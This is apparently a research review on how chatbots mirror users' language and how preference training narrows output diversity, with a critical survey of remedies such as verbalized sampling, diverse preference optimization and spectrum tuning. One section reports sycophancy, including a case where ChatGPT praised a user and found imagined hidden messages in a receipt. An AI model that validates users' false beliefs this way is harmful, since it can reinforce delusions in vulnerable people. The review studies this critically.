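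In OLMo 3, the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 in the pretrained model to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but its stories beat the pretrained model's only about half the time. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure variety among the good stories alone, so the lost stories could have been original or just badly written.

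## When close alignment helps, and how to reduce the excess

Some linguistic alignment is worth keeping, and some of the variety that training removes consists only of errors. If a user calls part of a boiler "the little tap underneath", a reply that uses those words is easier to follow than one that says "the filling loop valve". I think the first thing to reduce is agreement with false or dangerous beliefs, followed by repetition that only makes replies longer.

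### Who benefits from alignment

Knoeferle and colleagues argue that a model that adapts could be easier to use for people of different ages and language backgrounds. Older adults can have trouble working out unfamiliar words from context, and people listening to a second language are slower to anticipate what comes next. A model that kept to words the user already knows would spare both groups some effort.

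But helping listeners is different from copying them. Knoeferle and colleagues describe an experiment in which older adults telling picture stories used more pronouns than younger adults when they returned to an earlier topic, which could make it unclear whom they meant. A model that copied this habit would be harder to follow. In another experiment, German speakers talked more slowly to non-native listeners, however proficient those listeners were, presumably to be understood.

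Users may also gain from adapting to the machine. Early, task-specific help prompts made it easier for older users of a smart-home assistant to adjust to what it could handle. Knoeferle and colleagues worry that people could gradually adopt a model's average style and lose features of their own speech, though they wonder whether this would matter when people are only talking to machines. The small shifts in pronoun use among GPT-4o's users are too uncertain to show that this is happening to them.

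Young children may need the most alignment. Parents align more with small children than adults do with each other, and children's language develops faster when their parents align more. In *Aligning to Adults Is Easy, Aligning to Children Is Hard*, French, D'Mello and von der Wense (2024) tested whether language models also align more with children. They took 10,000 excerpts from adult conversations in Switchboard and 10,000 from conversations between parents and children aged two to three and a half. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and two chat versions of Llama 2 write the last line of each excerpt, then used ALIGN to compare it with the line before.

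French and colleagues also paired each set of replies with random contexts. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how much higher the scores were with the real context.

| Who wrote the reply | Words, to adults | Grammar, to adults | Meaning, to adults | Words, to children | Grammar, to children | Meaning, to children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.209 | 0.131 | 0.230 |
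| GPT-3.5 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.073 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 0.166 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.176 | 0.107 | 0.190 |

Llama 2 aligned more than people did when talking with adults, but less than parents did when talking with children, so the same model can align too much in one setting and too little in another. French and colleagues conclude that the models aligned about equally with both audiences, but the gaps in the table suggest that the models aligned more with children and that people's alignment increased more.

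More alignment didn't produce better replies. French and colleagues rated a sample of replies from 1 (makes minimal sense) to 5 (ideal). GPT-3.5 averaged 4.37 with adults and 3.86 with children, while both Llama models scored below 3.5 and sometimes just repeated the previous line. The researchers still suggest that a model like Llama 2 might suit children or language learners, who may care less about new information. This is a guess, because the link between parents' alignment and children's progress is a correlation, and parents who align more may also talk or read more with their children.

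### Trust, stereotypes and delusions

French and colleagues cite research in which chatbots that matched users' words made conversations less frustrating. This is a benefit if the chatbot is reliable, but users who trust it more because it sounds like them may believe its mistakes. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) cite a finding that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. This shows that style can mislead people, though the finding concerns length rather than mirroring.

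A model could also adapt to a stereotype of the user's group instead of to the user. Research that Knoeferle and colleagues review found that women use more pronouns on average and men more swear words, but these averages are a poor guide to how any one person talks. Some stereotypes are wrong, such as the belief that women talk much more than men. In a study of mostly university students, women spoke about 16,200 words a day and men about 15,700, a negligible difference. People make this kind of mistake when they converge on how they expect a partner to talk. Models might too, but this is an inference from human behaviour, not a measured effect in chatbots.

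The most serious proposed harm is that chatbots could feed delusions. Augustin and colleagues call their hypothesis the "amplification spiral" and suggest that three habits reinforce each other:

- **Linguistic alignment:** The chatbot mirrors the user's words and grammar.
- **Hyperpersonalized generation:** It builds new content from the user's own ideas and history.
- **Sycophancy:** It validates the user's beliefs without testing them against reality.

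In one case from media reports, a user asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It replied "Great eye", which is sycophantic, and reportedly found references to the user's mother, an ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies, which is hyperpersonalized. In the review's example of mirroring, a user wrote in short, panicked sentences when a romantic partner played by Gemini seemed to have vanished, and Gemini's usually long replies became short too.

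Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. In the first published clinical case, the patient relapsed after returning to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication. The largest analysis of delusional chats they cite covers 391,562 messages from 19 users. More than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic, and conversations tended to continue after it endorsed a delusion. These figures describe such conversations, but data from 19 users can't establish how often they occur or whether the replies made anyone worse.

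In an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for distorting the user's sense of reality. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which would be over half a million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Many of them could have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT.

The evidence against sycophancy is stronger than the evidence against mirroring. According to Augustin and colleagues, preliminary experiments found that sycophantic replies made people more certain of their beliefs, and simulated conversations suggest that sycophancy plays a causal role in delusions. No one has yet studied whether closer linguistic alignment makes delusions more likely. Their review overstates one result about mirroring. It describes the grammar of two GPT-4o agents as becoming more like that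 of human conversation, but the original study found that the two agents' grammar became more alike.

### What the remedies were tested on

Most proposed remedies aim at diversity, so they may do nothing about echoing or agreement. The table shows what the tests described below measured.

| Remedy | Linguistic alignment | Stance agreement | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for natural speech or varied turns | Yes | No | Yes |
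| Asking for replies of human length | Yes | No | No |
| Raising the temperature | No | No | Yes |
| Verbalized sampling | No | Indirectly | Yes |
| Choosing among several models | No | No | Yes |
| Diverse preference optimization | No | No | Yes |
| Spectrum tuning | No | No | Yes |
| Models trained to write as users | No | Partly | Yes |

### Asking for a different style

When Mayor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to include "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" in the invented telephone calls, it overused "oh" and still underused the other two. Its rate of "oh" rose from 0.16 to 1.19 per 100 words, compared with 0.57 for people. "Uh-huh" reached only 0.12, far below the human rate, and "okay" stayed near zero. The words often appeared where a person wouldn't have used them, as also happened in Claude's turns that opened with "oh".

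GPT-4's alignment score for words fell almost to the human level, but its score for grammar rose slightly. The same prompt also asked for fuller openings and closings, so the three words may not have caused either change. Asking Claude to vary the format of its turns didn't bring its grammar alignment down to the human level. The paper's text and table differ on which of two Claude collections had this instruction, but both scored more than twice as high as people for grammar.

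Asking for shorter replies looks more promising, because length explains much of the overlap that users see. French and colleagues asked the models for replies about as long as the human ones, since the models otherwise wrote too much. With this instruction, GPT-3.5's grammar score with adults was 0.443, almost the same as the human score of 0.444. Llama 2 still scored higher than people, so matching length doesn't remove all the excess. French and colleagues didn't compare these replies with unrestricted ones, so it's unclear how much the instruction helped. A shorter reply may also leave out something the user needed.

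### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes a model more likely to choose less probable words, so it should reduce echoing when a repeated word is the most probable choice. Consistent with this, irrelevant words from the prompt influenced Llama's replies most at temperature zero. But none of these studies tested whether a higher temperature brings a model's linguistic alignment closer to the human level.

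Raising the temperature to increase diversity also lowers quality, because it makes bad words more likely along with good ones. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B invent people with a name, a city and a job, and quality fell sharply when they raised the temperature. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues that no method based only on word probabilities can reliably cure mode collapse, because the model's internal activity has become confined to a small region. That paper's definition of mode collapse includes looping within a single text as well as similar replies to the same prompt.

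### Asking for several replies at once

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text, and they propose a remedy that needs no retraining. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for several replies with a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A program can then pick one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. The user can also ask only for replies with a probability below 10%, which increases variety further.

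The idea is that a model can give its most typical answer and still produce variety if the prompt asks for a varied set. The most typical answer to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes it is a list of different ones. Asking for each joke's probability is meant to bring the list closer to the range the model learned in pretraining.

When a model was asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", it wrote three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing behind the turntables. Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as direct requests.

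Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of replies from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One reply at a time | A plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. Plain lists also helped in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where asking for all the answers in one prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time.

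Verbalized sampling seems to recover variety that preference training hides. For a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the variety of directly requested poems fell from 20.8% after instruction tuning to 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% at both stages, compared with 45.4% for the pretrained model. A change of prompt couldn't have brought back the other poems if the model had lost them altogether.

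Verbalized sampling can lower quality, especially in smaller models. Asking the model to reason first reduced this loss, and in larger models reversed it. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. A program that generates five replies but shows only one wastes most of its output.

Zhang and colleagues also tested conversations in which a GPT-4.1 agent tried to persuade a simulated person to donate to charity. The models playing that person chose each turn from several candidates. This brought donations closer to those of real people and made the wording more varied, though it was still more complex than people's. Donations are indirect evidence about stance agreement, since a character can give in too easily or resist too much. But the paper's measures of "linguistic alignment" compare the models' style with people's in general, so they don't show whether the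 models echoed the persuader less.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues adapted verbalized sampling to characters' names. The model writes a story with gaps for the names, then proposes several sets of names with probabilities. A program counts how often each name has appeared and favours sets whose names have been used less. The gaps and proposals alone cut repeated names by 89% on average, and adding the count raised this to 95%. The names stayed about as natural as before, whereas banning overused names more than halved the share that appeared in official registers. The count matters because verbalized sampling alone doesn't track the names given to other users, so each user could get a varied list that contains the same names as everyone else's.

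### Choosing among models

Another option is to use more than one model. Liu and colleagues had 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families each give 50 answers to the same requests. Their measure, *diversity coverage*, adds up the quality scores of all the different answers and divides by the highest possible total, so repeating an excellent answer adds little to the score.

On requests from WildChat, the best single model scored 23.8%. Choosing the best model for every request would have scored 33.0%, but that requires running all 18 models first. A small program that predicted which model to use scored 26.3%. It gave fewer distinct answers per request than the best single model (38.1 versus 42.6), but they were better. Choosing a model for each request therefore helps, but the program achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

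### Rewarding rare replies in training

Lanchantin and colleagues change which replies a model learns from in preference training. Ordinary DPO often uses the highest-scoring reply as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring reply as the rejected one. Their method, *diverse preference optimization*, uses the most unusual of the good replies and the most ordinary of the bad ones. If eight good metaphors compare time to a river and one compares it to a weaver, the weaver metaphor becomes the preferred reply even if a river metaphor scores slightly higher. A setting called ρ determines how far below the best score a reply can fall and still count as good.

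For the invented people, the researchers measured what share of the names, cities and jobs were different. The average was 24% for the original Llama 3.1 8B, 9% after ordinary preference training and 54% after the diverse version, with almost no change in quality scores. In both kinds of training, the model kept generating new replies to learn from. The paper's summary reports that the diverse version gave 45.6% more diversity than the ordinary one, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. The diverse version gave more than six times as many different answers.

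The gains for full stories were much smaller. The main result, 74.6% more diversity than DPO, was measured on lists of five story keywords, and quality was 6.4% lower. The original Llama then wrote paragraph-long stories from these keywords. When quality was close to DPO's, stories from the new method's keywords had about 4% more distinct words than those from DPO's keywords, but slightly fewer than those from the original model's keywords. The setting with the most variety gave 20% more distinct words than the original model, but its quality score was 5% lower.

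Rewarding unusual replies could also make them shorter, because common measures of diversity give short text higher scores. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) proposes a way to choose training pairs that controls for length. Other researchers have built diversity into reinforcement learning, and *PRISM* (2026) lists methods that reward rare outcomes or use a divergence that penalizes leaving out likely answers.

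Lanchantin's method works with any measure of diversity, so developers could try rejecting the replies that echo the user most. They would need to decide how much echoing is too much, since a reply that avoided all the user's words would be hard to follow.

### Training on many people's answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reproduce a range of answers. The data cover more than 90 tasks, including surveys, poems and random numbers. Each training example describes a task and then gives several answers in random order. Training starts from the pretrained model, which learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. Because many first answers are possible, the model predicts best when it spreads probability over all of them.

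They applied this to Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. One test asked the models to predict a person's next answer in the World Values Survey from that person's earlier answers. The new version of Gemma was only slightly more accurate than the chat-tuned one, choosing the right answer 43% of the time compared with 40%. But the chat-tuned version was far too confident in its choices. The average penalties imply that it typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 2%, compared with 22% for the pretrained version and 26% for the new one.

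Sorensen and colleagues report that their models often covered more of the possible answers than either the pretrained or the chat-tuned versions. But their models are not chat assistants, because the training leaves out chat data and replaces the user and assistant roles with a description, an input and an output.

Spectrum tuning could even increase echoing. It trains a model to adjust its output to the examples in the prompt, an ability that chat tuning often weakened. Pretrained models, which have more of this ability, also copy more of their partners' words and grammar. A model that adapts better to a user's opinions or style might also copy more, but this would need to be tested in conversations.

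### Models trained to write as users

The simulated users described earlier were too cooperative and too alike, partly because developers had trained the models as assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to play the user instead. They had GPT-4o summarize what the user wanted in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. They then trained Llama 3 8B to write the user's messages from the summary and the conversation so far, and to determine when to stop. Starting from the pretrained version worked better than starting from the chat-tuned one.

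The resulting model, UserLM-8b, opened conversations with as much variety as real users. It scored 94.6% on a measure of how rarely opening messages share words, compared with 94.0% for real users and 74.4% for GPT-4o playing a user. It was also better at ending conversations than assistants prompted to play users.

One test came close to measuring stance agreement. A simulated user asked a question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and suggested another topic. UserLM-8b was better at sticking to the original question than assistant models prompted to play the user. This test measures whether a simulated user gives in to an assistant, so it doesn't show that the same training would make an assistant less sycophantic. Naous and colleagues also compared the simulated users' wording with the summaries of what those users wanted, but this doesn't measure how much the users echoed the assistant.

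An assistant can appear less capable when the simulated user is more realistic. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and maths problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Part of that drop probably reflects the vague and indirect way real people ask for things. But a simulated user could also make problems harder by leaving out facts that a real person would have given. Only a comparison with people working on the same problems would show which score is closer to how GPT-4o performs with real users.
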